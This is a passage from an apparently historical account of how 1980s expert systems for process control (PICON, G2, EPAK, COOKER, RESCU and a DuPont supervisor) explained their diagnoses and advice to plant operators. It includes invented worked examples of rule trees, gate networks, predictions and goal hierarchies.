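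The expert systems in his design were used only where several adjustments could correct the same problem. A small set of rules chose one adjustment, and a simple procedure then made it. Conventional methods usually assume that all the available variables should move together. An operator more often picks one, considering cost, stability and how quickly the process will respond, and sometimes makes no change. A program that works the same way takes actions that an operator can recognise, and each log entry can cover a single adjustment.

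Skeirik saw no need for these expert systems to explain their reasoning while they ran. They took their data from the plant instead of questioning a user, as MYCIN did, so they had no questions to justify. He relied on people being able to read the rules at other times. Engineers entered the rules through fill-in templates in near-natural language, and the software stored them in that form. There were three classes of rules. Retrieval rules turned a number into a description, so that a steam flow of 9.6 t/h might become "near its limit". Analysis rules drew conclusions from descriptions, and action rules carried out a command when a given description applied.

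Here the designer makes the program explainable by changing its behaviour until a short account of it can be complete. A trace of a continuous controller would be accurate but useless, because it would contain hundreds of tiny entries a day. The single entry for 09:00 records everything the supervisor did to the steam that morning, but not the justification. An operator can learn from the log that the steam rose because the feed rose, but not why the ratio is 0.2, just as MYCIN's rules omitted the causes behind them.

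The wording of the reasons is a more serious weakness. In Skeirik's design, engineers write the functions that generate the messages, so the reason in a log entry can be canned text, which may stop matching what the program does, as Swartout had warned. The time and amount are easy to check against the plant's own records, but the reason is reliable only if engineers keep the text up to date or the function builds it from the same values that triggered the action. When an expert system has chosen between two adjustments, the function would also have to record why the system rejected the other one.

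Skeirik states that DuPont had successfully demonstrated the method on a process for dimethyl terephthalate, a raw material for polyester. The task was to limit an impurity that averaged about 22 parts per million in the product by adjusting the steam to two distillation columns or the feed to the first. The sample screens refer to numbered variables in the plant's database, which supports the claim that the software ran there. But Skeirik says only that "various novel aspects" of the system were demonstrated at the plant, and does not single out the log. Much of the rest of the patent describes what a supervisor should "preferably" do, and an inventor can patent a log without showing that operators read it. DuPont later assigned the patent to Pavilion Technologies, so someone saw commercial value in it. Stanley's survey of DuPont's expert systems, written four years after the filing, does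 not mention Skeirik's software.

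## Reasoning shown as diagrams in PICON and G2

G2, which DuPont adopted after FALCON, grew out of an earlier package called PICON. Lisp Machine Inc. (LMI), a Massachusetts maker of computers for artificial intelligence, introduced PICON in about 1984, and some of its developers later built G2 at another company, Gensym. Both packages were shells for real-time expert systems, and engineers used them to draw the plant on the screen and write rules that referred to the drawing. In PICON, an operator could click on a message to see a diagram of the rules behind it. In G2, engineers could also draw the reasoning itself as a network of logic gates and use colour to show its current state.

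### A PICON rule and its tree

LMI's 1986 training course shows in detail how PICON worked. In its exercises, students build a small program to monitor a tank.

PICON users first draw the tank and its sensors. Each sensor has a currency interval, the time for which PICON treats a reading as valid. The outflow meter's interval is 15 seconds, after which a rule that needs the flow has to wait for a new reading.

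Next the students write a rule, either by typing it or by choosing words from menus that offer only what the grammar allows. Its condition is `if flow-delta > 0 and L1 > tank-level-limit`. L1 is the level in the tank, and two separate definitions set flow-delta to the inflow minus the outflow and the limit to 586. PICON checks the rule every ten seconds. If both parts hold, it concludes that the level is rising and sends the operator the message "Tank level is too high!" Clicking on the message brings up a tree, which would look roughly like this:

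```
"Tank level is too high!"
   |
   +-- RULE: flow-delta > 0 and L1 > tank-level-limit
         |
         +-- flow-delta = F1 - F2
         |      +-- sensor F1 (inflow)
         |      +-- sensor F2 (outflow)
         |
         +-- sensor L1 (level)
         |
         +-- tank-level-limit = 586
```

This diagram is a rule trace, and it corrects a misleading message. In the course's simulation, the level starts at 500 and the two flows rise and fall on a five-minute cycle. If both flows start their cycle together and the simulator updates the level once a second, the level passes 586 after about 107 seconds, peaks near 606 at 150 seconds and drops below 586 again at about 193. The rule stops applying at the peak, when more liquid starts to leave the tank than enters it, although the level stays too high for another 43 seconds. An operator who has seen the tree knows that the message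 refers to a level that is both high and rising.

LMI's instructor said the tree was "not truly an explanation" but was useful because it showed the rules in English. The course does not elaborate, but the remark fits the usual complaint that traces contain no justification. The remark carries some weight because LMI was selling the feature.

A small error in the course also illustrates Swartout's warning about canned text. The instructions define the limit as 586 but give it as 585 a few lines later. The tree would have shown the correct figure, since PICON built it from the definitions.

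In one exercise, students press a key to resume the inference engine when they have finished with the tree. PICON therefore seems to have stopped reasoning while somebody studied an explanation, at least on the training machines. That would have been a good reason not to open one during a process upset.

### Focusing on one part of the plant

A large plant needs thousands of rules, too many for a 1980s computer to check every few seconds. LMI's solution was to copy how control room operators work. While everything is normal, operators watch a few gauges, and when one goes out of range, they look closely at that part of the process. J. Dreussi of LMI explained this approach at a symposium in Ottawa in March 1987. CANMET, Canada's mineral and energy research centre, published the talk in the symposium's proceedings (CANMET, 1987).

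PICON did this with a command called "focus". In dwr's course, one rule regularly compares the flows into and out of a tank. If they differ by more than 4, the rule makes the engine focus on the tank. The engine then checks a second rule, until then idle, which the engineer has marked as belonging to the tank. This rule tests whether the level is rising and above 53. To find out whether it is rising, the engine chains backward to the definition of "rising". Overall, the engine chains forward, but only for equipment that seems to have a problem.

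Focusing gave the tree some of the strategy that Clancey had found missing from MYCIN's traces. Under the first rule, an imbalance in the flows is grounds for examining the tank. In the exercise, students click on the resulting message and study how the chaining appears in the tree, so the tree apparently included the first rule. The drawback of focusing is that rules not scheduled for regular checking run only when other rules trigger them. If a fault does not disturb the flows, the second rule will not run, even though it might have detected the fault.

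Dreussi considered it essential that operators could ask why PICON had sent a message. He also thought nobody was working on how to be sure that a knowledge base with hundreds of thousands of rules contained no errors. The tree was little help with this, because it let people check only the rules behind a single message, and only after PICON had sent it.

### Which refineries used PICON

The evidence that refineries used PICON is thin. *Expert Systems in Process Control* (Moore, 1986) says that several plants had applied expert systems to help operators responsible for thousands of measurements. *Process Control Using a Real Time Expert System* (Moore, Rosenof and Stanley, 1990) says that some early real-time designs for diagnosing process faults went online "in refineries and other sites". It does not name the refineries, describe what the programs did there, or say that the programs were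 all PICON. Dreussi's talk does not name a refinery either. PICON probably ran in at least one refinery, but it is not known which one, what PICON advised there, or whether anybody clicked on its messages.

Most of the evidence about G2 comes from people who sold it, including Stanley, Moore and Rosenof, who all worked for Gensym. Stanley had spent eleven years at Exxon Chemical before joining in 1987, and he led the development of one of Gensym's products. His 1991 survey of applications is the main source for the two installations described below. These accounts are probably accurate about how the software worked, which customers could check. They are less reliable about how well it worked, partly because a supplier chooses which customers to write about.

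### Objects and expiry times in G2

By 1990, according to Moore and colleagues, G2 was in use at 200 sites, and one application had 5,000 objects and the equivalent of 7,500 rules. G2's rules could refer to a whole class of equipment and to whatever was connected to it. In one of their examples, if the pressure in any reactor exceeds its maximum, the engine invokes the overpressure rules for all the equipment connected to that reactor. The engine finds that equipment by following the lines on the drawing.

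This addressed one of FALCON's main weaknesses. When engineers add a pipe to a plant, they can add it to the drawing, and the general rules will apply to it without being rewritten. The drawing also let operators check part of the program's knowledge without reading any rules. They know which pump feeds which vessel, and Stanley writes that users easily spotted mistakes in the drawing of their plant.

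G2 gave every value a time stamp and an expiry time. A conclusion normally expired as soon as any value it was based on expired. For example, if a level reading taken at 10:00:00 is valid for 60 seconds and a flow reading taken at 10:00:40 is valid for 10 seconds, a conclusion based on both expires at 10:00:50, although the level reading is valid until 10:01:00. Unless a new flow reading has arrived by then, the conclusion lapses, even though nothing has contradicted it. The same mechanism stopped the engine from combining values from different moments. If one reading expired while the engine was waiting for a slower one, the engine fetched the first again.

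A trace that omits these details can mislead. A warning may disappear because a sensor has stopped reporting, but an operator will naturally think that the problem has gone. Moore and colleagues also describe a rule that takes a reactor temperature from the first of four sources that has a current value: the sensor, a model estimate, a figure entered by hand, and a default. A trace stating only that the temperature is above 200 would not show which source the rule had used, and most operators would trust a live sensor far more than a default. The absence of a warning was ambiguous too, because engineers could arrange for G2 to switch off whole groups of rules when the computer was overloaded.

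A competing company, MITech, filed a patent application in 1989 for a similar system. In *Method and apparatus for real-time control*, Carrette, Clancy and Fossheim describe an "explanation tree" with the conclusion on the left and the original data on the right. A user could trace a message back through a logic diagram to the sensor readings and plot each one's recent history. The plots were a useful addition because a trend often shows whether a reading is believable. The system could also send advice to the consoles of the distributed control system, so operators would not need to watch another screen.

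### From answers to pictures

Stanley describes a program whose knowledge is always on view, whereas MYCIN composed an explanation when a physician asked for one. The objects that engineers use to build the program also appear on the operators' screens, where they change colour with their status. The rules are close enough to English for operators to read. He argues that because operators can see, test and query this knowledge, they can learn from it and help to improve it. During an upset, glancing at a coloured drawing is also much faster than typing a question.

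One of Stanley's own examples suggests that people will sometimes accept a program without seeing its reasoning. Foxboro sold a self-tuning controller called EXACT, which it advertised as an expert system. Stanley reports that it succeeded in numerous applications, but he also quotes a description of its code as 10 to 15 pages of FORTRAN or C, "illegible to outsiders (even to the concept inventor!)". Engineers could presumably judge EXACT by watching whether the loop settled. They have far fewer chances to see whether a program's advice about a rare fault is right, so the program's reasons probably matter more in that case.

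Some developers drew the logic as diagrams of connected gates instead of writing it as readable rules. An AND gate's output is true only when all its inputs are true, while an OR gate needs just one true input. The Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear safety programme, used G2 to build SAS-II, a system in which networks of AND, OR and NOT gates set off alarms in place of the equivalent rules. Exxon was building a diagnostic toolkit on the same principle.

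Gensym turned the idea into a product, the G2 Diagnostic Assistant. Fraleigh, Stanley and a third colleague (1991) describe its graphical language for detecting malfunctions, filtering alarms and displaying information. An engineer built a diagnosis by connecting blocks on the screen. The table of contents of Gensym's *G2 Diagnostic Assistant Reference Manual* (2007) lists the blocks in roughly the order that data pass through them. Readings come in through entry points, filters smooth them, observation blocks turn numbers into true or false values, and logic gates combine the results.

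### One alarm through a small network

The following network is invented, but it uses a fault that Stanley gives as typical of Monsanto's experience. At the top of a distillation column, vapour condenses and collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. A pump returns some of the liquid to the column, and the rest leaves through a valve as product. The column needs the returned liquid to separate the mixture properly. If the level in the drum falls, a controller closes the product valve a little. If the valve is stuck, the drum continues to empty, liquid stops returning to the column, and the product is off specification about half an hour after the valve failed.

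At 09:21 the network is in this state:

```
A  Controller has closed the valve by
   more than 10 points in a minute      TRUE --+
   [50% to 36% open]                           |

+-- AND 1 --+
B  Product flow has fallen by less             |   TRUE    |
   than 0.5 t/h in that minute          TRUE --+           |
   [12.0 to 11.9 t/h]                                      +-- OR --+

|  TRUE  |
C  Cooling water is below 80 t/h       FALSE --------------+        |
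   [104 t/h]                                                        |

+-- AND 2
D  Drum level has fallen by more                                    |   TRUE
   than 3 points in a minute            TRUE -----------------------+     |
   [50% to 46%]                                                           v

ALARM: REFLUX DRUM EMPTYING
```

A and B together mean that the controller has signalled the valve to close but the flow has hardly changed. C represents a different cause, a loss of cooling water, which would stop the vapour from condensing. Either cause is enough to satisfy the OR gate. D confirms that the drum is losing liquid, and the second AND gate sets off the alarm.

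The operator can see from the network that the suspected cause is the valve, not the cooling water, and can send somebody to inspect it. A MYCIN-style trace would have listed only A, B and D, the conditions that led to the alarm. The network also shows C, which was false, so the operator knows that the program checked the cooling water and ruled it out. MYCIN users had to ask separately, after the consultation, about what had been ruled out. The network also shows that B relies on a single flow meter. If the meter had frozen at 12.0 t/h, B would be true even if the valve were working perfectly.

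The network does not include the justification for its connections. An operator has to know already that a partly closed valve should pass less liquid, and will find no reason for the figures of 10 points and 0.5 t/h. The network also does not indicate how likely the diagnosis is or predict what will happen next. The operator has to work out that, at four points a minute, the drum will be empty in about eleven and a half minutes.

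Causes that the engineer forgot are also missing. If somebody cuts the steam at the base of the column, less vapour will reach the top and the drum level will fall. D will then be true and C false. If A and B are not both true, the OR gate will stay false and there will be no alarm. An operator who is waiting for an alarm will not see this gap, but an engineer can find it more easily in the diagram than in a list of rules, because the diagram shows that D has no effect without one of the two listed causes.

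Diagrams have a size limit too. This one has four inputs and fits on half a page, but a network that covered a whole unit would fill many screens, and the operator would have to find the right one. The diagram's colours show the current state, so, as with a trace, the program must save the earlier data for anyone who reviews the alarm later. Gensym's product still had written explanations. The *G2 Diagnostic Assistant API Reference* lists settings for an explanation queue as well as an alarm queue.

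### Sensor and valve checks at Krummrich

Monsanto used G2 at its Krummrich chemical plant to look for small faults, such as frozen valves and blocked tank vents, before they caused major upsets. Its internal studies had found that major upsets often began with small problems that set off no immediate alarm and that operators had overlooked. Once an upset was under way, operators had trouble interpreting the data and responding correctly. The system went online in September 1989.

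Stanley reports that the program analysed 200 of the plant's 475 sensors and 100 of its 135 control loops. Valves and sensors fail in much the same ways everywhere, so Monsanto's engineers wrote general checks instead of 300 separate sets of rules, and the program applied them by analysing the drawing of the plant. Gate AND 1 in the example above is one of these checks, and would work for almost any valve with a flow meter behind it. The general checks were sufficient for flows, levels, electric currents and control loops, but the engineers sometimes had to write special logic for pressures and temperatures. Monsanto later installed parts of the library at other sites.

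General checks are also easier to explain, an advantage Stanley does not mention. An operator could hardly have known all of FALCON's equipment-specific rules, but an operator at Krummrich who had once understood why the program flagged a valve as suspect would understand the same message about any other valve. The system also displayed troubleshooting documentation on the screen, where operators could look up what to do about a fault. Like any canned text, it could go out of date.

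False alarms were a problem here, as at DuPont, and more checks produce more of them. If each of 300 checks gives a false result only once a month, operators receive about ten false messages a day. Like DuPont, Monsanto waited for repeated detections before sending a message, and the delay did little harm with the faults it was looking for. Stanley estimates that a program could detect the stuck reflux valve in well under a minute, while the product stays within specification for half an hour. A program that waits three minutes to be sure still leaves the operator most of the half hour.

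The delay was a bigger problem for the explanation. A message at 09:24 about a valve that stuck at 09:20 would puzzle an operator looking at the current readings unless it gave the time when the program first detected the fault. To rely on the system properly, operators also needed to know which instruments it checked. More than half of the sensors were outside the system, and the absence of a message about one of those was no evidence that the sensor was working.

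Stanley does not give the rate of false alarms before or after Monsanto introduced the delay, or report what the operators thought of the system. His statement that there were false alarms is believable, because a supplier has little reason to invent it. The coverage figures are also specific enough to trust. Monsanto itself estimated that the system saved it money, and Stanley reports that estimate.

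### EPAK and what-if prediction

EPAK, a supervisory control system built on G2 and sold by the Finnish company ABB AFORA, advised operators at a Norske Skog paper mill in Norway. Operators had to approve each change. The system was meant to keep the paper's quality steady and reduce differences between shifts. According to Stanley, it contained three kinds of knowledge. The first classified each property of the paper as high, low or OK. The second selected a correction, either a step in one control setting or a combination of steps in up to three, balanced to avoid side effects. The third predicted the effects of a change.

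Engineers ranked the possible corrections and could change the ranking while the system was running, for example to suit a different customer. As with Monsanto's checks, people could inspect much of the knowledge. The predictions came mainly from a "quality matrix", which the screen showed as up to ten control settings with lines connecting them to the paper qualities they affected. Engineers and operators had given each line a different coefficient for each grade of paper.

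The matrix was a linear model with time delays. Linear means that doubling a change doubles its effect and that the effects of several changes add up. An invented example with two settings and two qualities shows how such a model works. Chemical pulp makes paper stronger but less opaque, while filler, a mineral powder, makes it more opaque but weaker. Let P(t) and F(t) be the total changes that operators have made by minute t to the shares of pulp and filler, in percentage points:

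```
change in strength at minute t  =   0.8 x P(t - 20)  -  0.5 x F(t - 10)
change in opacity at minute t   =  -0.3 x P(t - 20)  +  0.6 x F(t - 10)
```

A change in pulp takes 20 minutes to affect the paper, and a change in filler takes 10. Suppose that the target for strength is 40.0 and the paper measures 38.4, while opacity is on target at 92.0. The program classifies strength as low and recommends raising pulp by 3 points and filler by 1.5. The operator wonders whether 2 points of pulp alone would be enough, and asks for a what-if prediction:

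| Minutes after the change | Recommended: strength | Recommended: opacity | Pulp alone: strength | Pulp alone: opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.40 | 92.0 | 38.40 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 37.65 | 92.9 | 38.40 | 92.0 |
| 20 | 40.05 | 92.0 | 40.00 | 91.4 |

The operator's plan uses less pulp, which is expensive, but leaves the paper less opaque. The recommendation meets both targets, though strength first drops from 38.40 to 37.65 because the filler takes effect before the pulp. Without this prediction, an operator might conclude after ten minutes that the advice was wrong and reverse it. An operator who has seen it can wait or try a third plan, holding the filler back for ten minutes so that both changes reach the paper together.

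EPAK also needed the predictions to make its own decisions. It often made a small change and checked the result before going further. If it had used only the latest measurement, it would have found the strength still low at minute 15 and recommended more pulp, although enough was already on its way. Stanley writes that EPAK kept track of earlier changes and based its actions on the deviations it predicted there would be once those changes had taken effect.

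A rule trace shows how the program reached its advice, while a what-if prediction shows what will happen if the operator follows it. Operators can compare the prediction with the paper twenty minutes later, and over some weeks will learn how far to trust it. They can also try out their own ideas, which no rule trace allowed. But when the operator has to decide, the prediction is not an independent check on the advice, because Stanley describes the knowledge behind the predictions as the inverse of the knowledge behind the corrections. If the program uses 0.8 for the effect of pulp on strength and the true figure is 0.4, it may recommend too little pulp and then predict that it will be enough. The mistake appears only when the paper is tested. A linear model may also fail after a large change, when the effects no longer simply add together.

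Stanley reports that the prediction was "very popular with the plant operators" and a major factor in winning their confidence. This is one of the most direct statements about how operators received explanations from any of these systems, but he offers little evidence for it, with no survey or count of how often operators used the feature. Trade magazines covered EPAK in 1990, and he cites an article in *Pulp & Paper* whose title refers to Norske Skog's use of an expert system to optimise quality. That is evidence that the system was installed, but there is no independent confirmation from the mill of what the operators thought of it. Stanley also uses sales language, writing that decisions about quality were now "always as good as the best operator's decisions".

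Still, the remark about prediction is more credible, because it praises one feature, and a supplier who only wanted to praise the product could have said that operators liked all of it. It is also plausible, since paper machines respond slowly and operators have to act long before they see the result. Like EPAK, a G2 program for a waste incinerator at 3M could make predictions. It let operators or engineers try out changes in a simulation and predicted the emissions from each drum of waste, although this account is also Stanley's.

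Stanley observes that in many systems of this kind operators routinely approved the recommendations, and that "the human acts as a random deadtime in the loop" (dead time is an engineering term for a delay before anything happens). If he was right, some operators may have enjoyed running their own experiments on the model while accepting most of its advice without much thought, rather than using the predictions to judge it. He expected many such systems to become closed-loop once people had enough confidence in them, and thought EPAK might be an example.

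## Advice to operators of batch plants in COOKER and RESCU

Most of the programs described so far monitored continuous processes, whose normal readings stay much the same from one hour to the next. A batch plant makes a fixed quantity at a time, in phases, and a reading that is normal in one phase may mean trouble in another. For example, workers need the lid of a pressure cooker open to fill it, but an open lid is dangerous during heating. Two advisory systems of the 1980s were built for batch plants. Honeywell's COOKER used a description of how a batch should proceed, and explained its advice when the operator asked. RESCU, funded by a club of British companies, advised operators at an ICI chemical plant on the quality of each batch.

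### Why COOKER's designers stopped listing problems

Honeywell, a maker of control equipment, had COOKER running in a factory control room by 1987. Allard and Kaemmerer, who helped develop it, do not name the factory or its product and explain the program with an example about baked beans. COOKER kept track of the phase each batch had reached. When something unexpected happened, it described the problem in words, recommended an action and indicated its urgency. It also sent a notice once conditions were back to normal, which avoided an ambiguity in G2, where a warning could also disappear because a sensor had stopped reporting.

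COOKER ran on a Lisp workstation that took its readings from Honeywell's TDC 2000 control system. The operator interface and the inference engine ran as separate, concurrent processes, so COOKER could presumably keep monitoring the plant while someone read an explanation. PICON apparently could not do this, at least on its training machines.

The first version relied on two kinds of expectation that the designers had found in operators. Operators expected certain conditions to hold, such as the pressure in a cooker staying below the level that opens a safety valve, and certain events to happen, such as the cooker passing a certain temperature by a certain time. When an expectation was not met, the program worked through a tree with the problem at its root, possible causes on its branches and advice at its leaves.

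This version soon became awkward to extend. The engineers had to write much of the knowledge twice. A rule that ended the heating phase at a given temperature needed a second rule to report a problem if the cooker took too long to get there. Each possible cause needed one rule to confirm it and another to reject it, and a cause shared by several problems, such as a loss of steam, was hard to reuse in other trees. The rules also depended so closely on the program's problem-solving method that changing it would have meant rewriting most of them. Worst of all, nobody could tell from the trees how many of the plant's possible problems they covered.

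A plant can go wrong in too many ways to list, but a successful batch follows a standard procedure. Allard and Kaemmerer therefore described correct operation and had the program treat any departure from it as a problem. They accept that a set of trees can, in principle, recognise and diagnose the same problems. While it is unfinished, however, a set of trees detects and diagnoses only the problems somebody has thought of, whereas an unfinished description of correct operation detects nearly every problem that affects a measured variable, although at first it can diagnose very few of them.

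### The goal hierarchy

The new version represented the process as a hierarchy of goals, an idea the designers took from research on planning programs. A goal could have these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Sequence | Subgoals that the plant must complete in order |
| Requisites | Subgoals that must stay satisfied until the main goal is complete |
| Success criterion | A test of whether the goal is complete |
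| Preventers | Subgoals that must all be satisfied together for the goal to succeed; if it fails, they are the possible causes |
| Problem-yet test | A test of whether an incomplete goal has become a problem, usually because time has run out |
| Text | An English description of the problem that exists if the goal is not satisfied |

The sequence captures what is peculiar to a batch process. The requisites treat each phase as a short continuous process with its own normal conditions. The bean-cooking hierarchy, slightly simplified and with the numbers given without units, looks like this:

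```
COOK A BATCH
   requisite:    steam supply pressure is 40
   problem if:   more than 4 hours have passed since the start

   1. LOAD BEANS
         requisite:   loader is locked
         success:     level switch is off (the beans have
                      reached the right level)

   2. COOK BEANS
         requisites:  cap is locked
                      pressure is 225
                      temperature is 220
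         success:     beans have cooked for 2 hours
```

COOKER ran a check called SATISFIEDP on the top goal over and over again. For any goal, the check has up to three stages:

1. *Advance.* The program checks the current subgoal in the sequence. If that subgoal is complete, the program moves on to the next and checks it too. If it is incomplete, the main goal is incomplete as well, and the program goes straight to stage 3.
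2. *Test for success.* Once the sequence is finished, or if there is none, the program applies the success criterion. If the goal has no success criterion, all its preventers must be satisfied. A goal that passes is complete, and the check ends there.
3. *Look for a problem.* If the goal is incomplete, the program checks its requisites and its problem-yet test. A broken requisite or a positive problem-yet test means that the goal has a problem. Otherwise the plant is simply still working on it.

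Suppose workers have just filled the cooker, shut the cap and pressurised it, but have not yet heated it. The program starts with Cook A Batch and finds that the current step is Load Beans. That goal has no sequence, so the program applies its success criterion. The level switch is off, so Load Beans is complete. Somebody has probably unlocked the loader by now, which breaks the requisite, but the program checks for success first and so never tests the requisite. This order prevents a pointless message about a phase that is over.

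The program moves on to Cook Beans. The beans have not yet cooked for two hours, so it checks for a problem. The cap is locked and the pressure is right, but the temperature is below 220, so the program marks Cook Beans as having a problem. Because this step is incomplete, Cook A Batch is too, but its own conditions are fine, since the steam supply is at 40 and four hours have not passed. COOKER reports a problem in the Cook Beans step and adds that the cooker is still too cool. The next cycle begins with Cook Beans because the program has recorded that loading is finished.

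The message traces the problem to one phase and one condition. But it would irritate an operator, because a cooker that has just been closed cannot be hot. With these definitions, COOKER would report a problem in every batch. Allard and Kaemmerer presumably wanted a short example, since elsewhere they write that the temperature should reach a threshold by a certain time during heating. An engineer could fix the hierarchy by inserting a step called Heat Up, with a temperature of 220 as its success criterion and a problem-yet test that becomes positive after, say, 40 minutes. The program would then report a problem only if heating was slow. Describing correct operation makes problems easy to notice, but it produces nuisance announcements if the engineer attaches a condition to the wrong phase.

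### From a failed goal to advice and reasons

COOKER took the wording of its messages from the text attached to the failed goals. To find a cause, it looked for the subgoals blocking those goals. Allard and Kaemmerer illustrate this with a valve, A, that cannot open unless valves B and C are closed and valve D is open. The success criterion for opening A is a switch that shows whether A is actually open. The preventers are the positions of B, C and D. If A stays shut and B is open, the program can identify B as the cause.

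Allard and Kaemmerer do not reproduce COOKER's screens, or explain how it set the urgency and composed the rationale. The hierarchy contains most of what it would have needed. Suppose that A admits steam to the bean cooker, that B has been left open, and that an hour and a half of the four hours has gone. An explanation built from the goals might read:

```
Problem:    The cooker is not up to temperature.
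            Steam valve A has not opened.
Advice:     Close valve B.
Urgency:    Within 30 minutes.

Rationale (on request):
            Valve A cannot open while valve B is open.
            Valve A must open to heat the cooker.
            The cooker must be hot to cook the beans.
```

The action is urgent because the batch must finish in four hours and the beans need two hours at full temperature, so the cooker has to be hot within two hours of the start. The first line of the rationale comes from the link between A and its preventer, and the others come from moving up the hierarchy. MYCIN also answered WHY by moving upward, but its goals were tasks for the program, such as identifying an organism, while COOKER's were goals for the plant. An explanation drawn from the plant's goals therefore gives the operator the purpose of the action, which a list of fired rules does not.

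It still omits the justification, so the operator does not learn why beans need a temperature of 220 or why the plant's designers linked A to B. The goal texts are also canned, and an engineer can forget to update them, but the risk is smaller than with a paragraph about a whole diagnosis because each text describes the failure of a single goal.

Now suppose that B, C and D are all in the right position and A still does not open. The program rules out the three causes it was programmed to check but continues to report that A is shut. When COOKER could not recommend a safe and appropriate response, it referred the operator to the shift coordinator, who had more experience. Unlike FALCON, it could at least identify the failed step when nobody had anticipated the fault. But the referral protected operators only when the program had no answer. If the switch on valve B had failed and wrongly showed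 B as open, COOKER would have given the operator a wrong answer.

Allard and Kaemmerer report that the hierarchies at the plant contained about 800 goals, and that one pass of the monitoring check took 477 milliseconds on average while the operator interface and data collection were also running. COOKER could therefore check the plant about twice a second, much more often than a phase lasting hours requires. Diagnosis took extra time, but an operator with half an hour to close a valve would hardly have noticed the delay.

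### When the operator does not answer

Advice to operators has to keep up with what people and equipment do after a diagnosis. Kaemmerer and Allard (1987), in *An Automated Reasoning Technique for Providing Moment-by-Moment Advice Concerning the Operation*, describe how COOKER followed a problem from its discovery until it was resolved. They designed the method without assuming that a fault has only one cause, that the operator will answer questions or follow advice, or that a problem will stay solved. Most of these assumptions were safe for a consultation program such as MYCIN.

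An invented example shows why these assumptions fail in a control room. A cooker is heating too slowly, and the program lists two possible causes, a half-closed steam valve and a blocked steam trap (the device that drains condensed water from the heating jacket). No instrument monitors the trap, so the program asks the operator whether it feels cold. The operator is busy with another line and does not reply. The program should leave the question on the screen and continue the diagnosis with sensor data, so that it does not get stuck waiting for an answer.

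At 10:05 the program advises the operator to open the steam valve fully. If it then assumed that the valve was open, it would conclude from the continuing low temperature that the valve was not the cause, and would give advice about the trap instead. But the operator may not have touched the valve, so the program has to look for evidence that somebody carried out the advice before it draws any conclusion from the result.

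At 10:15 the operator opens the half-closed valve and the temperature rises, but at 10:40 it begins to fall again. The valve may have slipped back, or the trap may have been blocked all along, with the extra steam compensating for a while. A program would miss the first possibility if it had ruled out the valve at 10:15, and the second if it had assumed a single cause and ruled out the trap as soon as it found the valve half closed.

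Explanations also have to reflect these changes. At 10:05 the reason for checking the trap is that it is one of two possible causes, but by 10:45 the reason is that the cooker is cooling again although the steam valve is fully open. If the program stored its first explanation and showed it to an operator who asked forty minutes later, it would mislead them.

### What the designers learned at the plant

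Once COOKER was connected to the plant, it reported operators' deliberate tests as problems. Operators occasionally put the process outside its normal conditions to find out whether a component was working. If an operator closes the steam supply for a minute to see whether a valve responds, for example, the steam pressure drops below 40 and a requisite fails. The resulting message is accurate, but the operator learns nothing from it. Asking for the rationale would not help, because the hierarchy recorded what the plant should be doing and had no way to record what the operator was trying to find out. Allard and Kaemmerer acknowledge that the hierarchy did not represent diagnostic procedures cleanly.

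The plant's engineers also turned down a planning component that the designers had considered adding. It could have worked out how to recover when a fault undid the result of an earlier step and the plant had to repeat that step. The engineers already had extensive standard operating procedures for such situations, and Allard and Kaemmerer write that they "do not need nor want" a program that invented solutions. Their choice is understandable, because other people have reviewed a standard procedure, operators have trained on it, and an operator who follows it can defend the decision afterwards. A new remedy would have needed a much fuller explanation, which the operator would have had to evaluate in the middle of a problem.

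COOKER's dependence on procedures was also a limitation. Allard and Kaemmerer thought the method could represent any batch or continuous process that consistently followed a standard operating procedure.

Both findings are credible because they describe shortcomings or unwanted features, which developers have little reason to invent. The developers' overall judgement that the method "has worked well" deserves less weight. They support it with facts about building the system: they installed a first version quickly, it could recognise problems in every phase, and they later added diagnoses and reused parts of the hierarchy. They do not report how many of its messages were correct, how often operators followed the advice, or whether anyone asked for the rationale. Allard had moved to Gensym by the time the paper appeared.

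### A club of companies and a detergent plant

RESCU, the Real-time Expert System Club of Users, was an organisation that gave its name to the program it paid for. The British government's Alvey Programme, which supported research in information technology, set up clubs so that companies could learn about expert systems by sharing the cost of one. *Transferring expert system technology to potential users* (Ray, 2014) describes clubs in nine business sectors, with independent contractors building a medium-sized system relevant to the members. RESCU was the first club. *RESCU club* (Leitch and Kraft, 1988) lists 23 companies and three universities as members, while the technical development manager of Systems Designers, the contractor, gives the total as 25 in *RESCU* (Shaw, 1987).

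The club chose an ICI plant in the north of England for its demonstration. The plant had two batch reactors making many kinds of ethoxylates, which are used in detergents. *A real-time knowledge based system for product quality control* (Leitch and Kraft, 1988) describes the operators' work. They entered a recipe into the Foxboro computer that ran the process sequence, started the batch and monitored it. At the end they judged its quality, sent a sample to the laboratory if they wished, and made an adjustment or took other remedial action if they thought it necessary. RESCU was to make recommendations at each of these decisions.

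Conventional control methods did not suit the task. Leitch, Kraft and Luntz (1991), in *RESCU. A real-time knowledge based system for process control*, mention wide variation in the quality of the raw materials and measurements that were uncertain or impossible to obtain. RESCU had to assess the plant and the raw materials, estimate instrument errors and predict product quality.

A small calculation shows how these uncertainties combine. The figures are invented and the chemistry simplified. An ethoxylate consists of an alcohol molecule with a chain of ethylene oxide units attached to it, and the length of the chain determines how the detergent behaves. The recipe calls for 5.0 tonnes of an alcohol weighing 200 kg per kilomole (a kilomole is a fixed number of molecules) and 9.9 tonnes of ethylene oxide, which weighs 44 kg per kilomole:

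```
alcohol:          5,000 / 200  =   25 kilomoles
ethylene oxide:   9,900 / 44   =  225 kilomoles
average chain:    225 / 25     =  9.0 units per molecule
```

The laboratory reports an average chain length of 8.8. The ethylene oxide meter may read high. If the reactor received 2 percent less than the 225 kilomoles displayed, the true amount is 220.5 kilomoles and the average is 8.82. Alternatively, the alcohol may have been damp. Water also takes up ethylene oxide, and 9 kg of water in addition to the 5 tonnes of alcohol adds half a kilomole, bringing the total to 25.5 kilomoles. Dividing 225 by 25.5 also gives 8.82. An operator cannot tell which of these causes is responsible from a single laboratory result.

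Both explanations call for adding about 0.2 tonnes of ethylene oxide to the batch in the reactor. But if the meter is at fault, every recipe will come out short until somebody recalibrates it, whereas damp alcohol will cause a shortfall only in batches made from the same delivery.

### How RESCU reasoned, and what it could explain

RESCU was a rule-based program. According to *AI in control systems engineering* (Linkens, 1990), it could chain forward and backward, and it stamped its data with times and periods of validity. It attached certainty factors to facts and rules. Leitch and colleagues add that a scheduler prioritized tasks when time was short.

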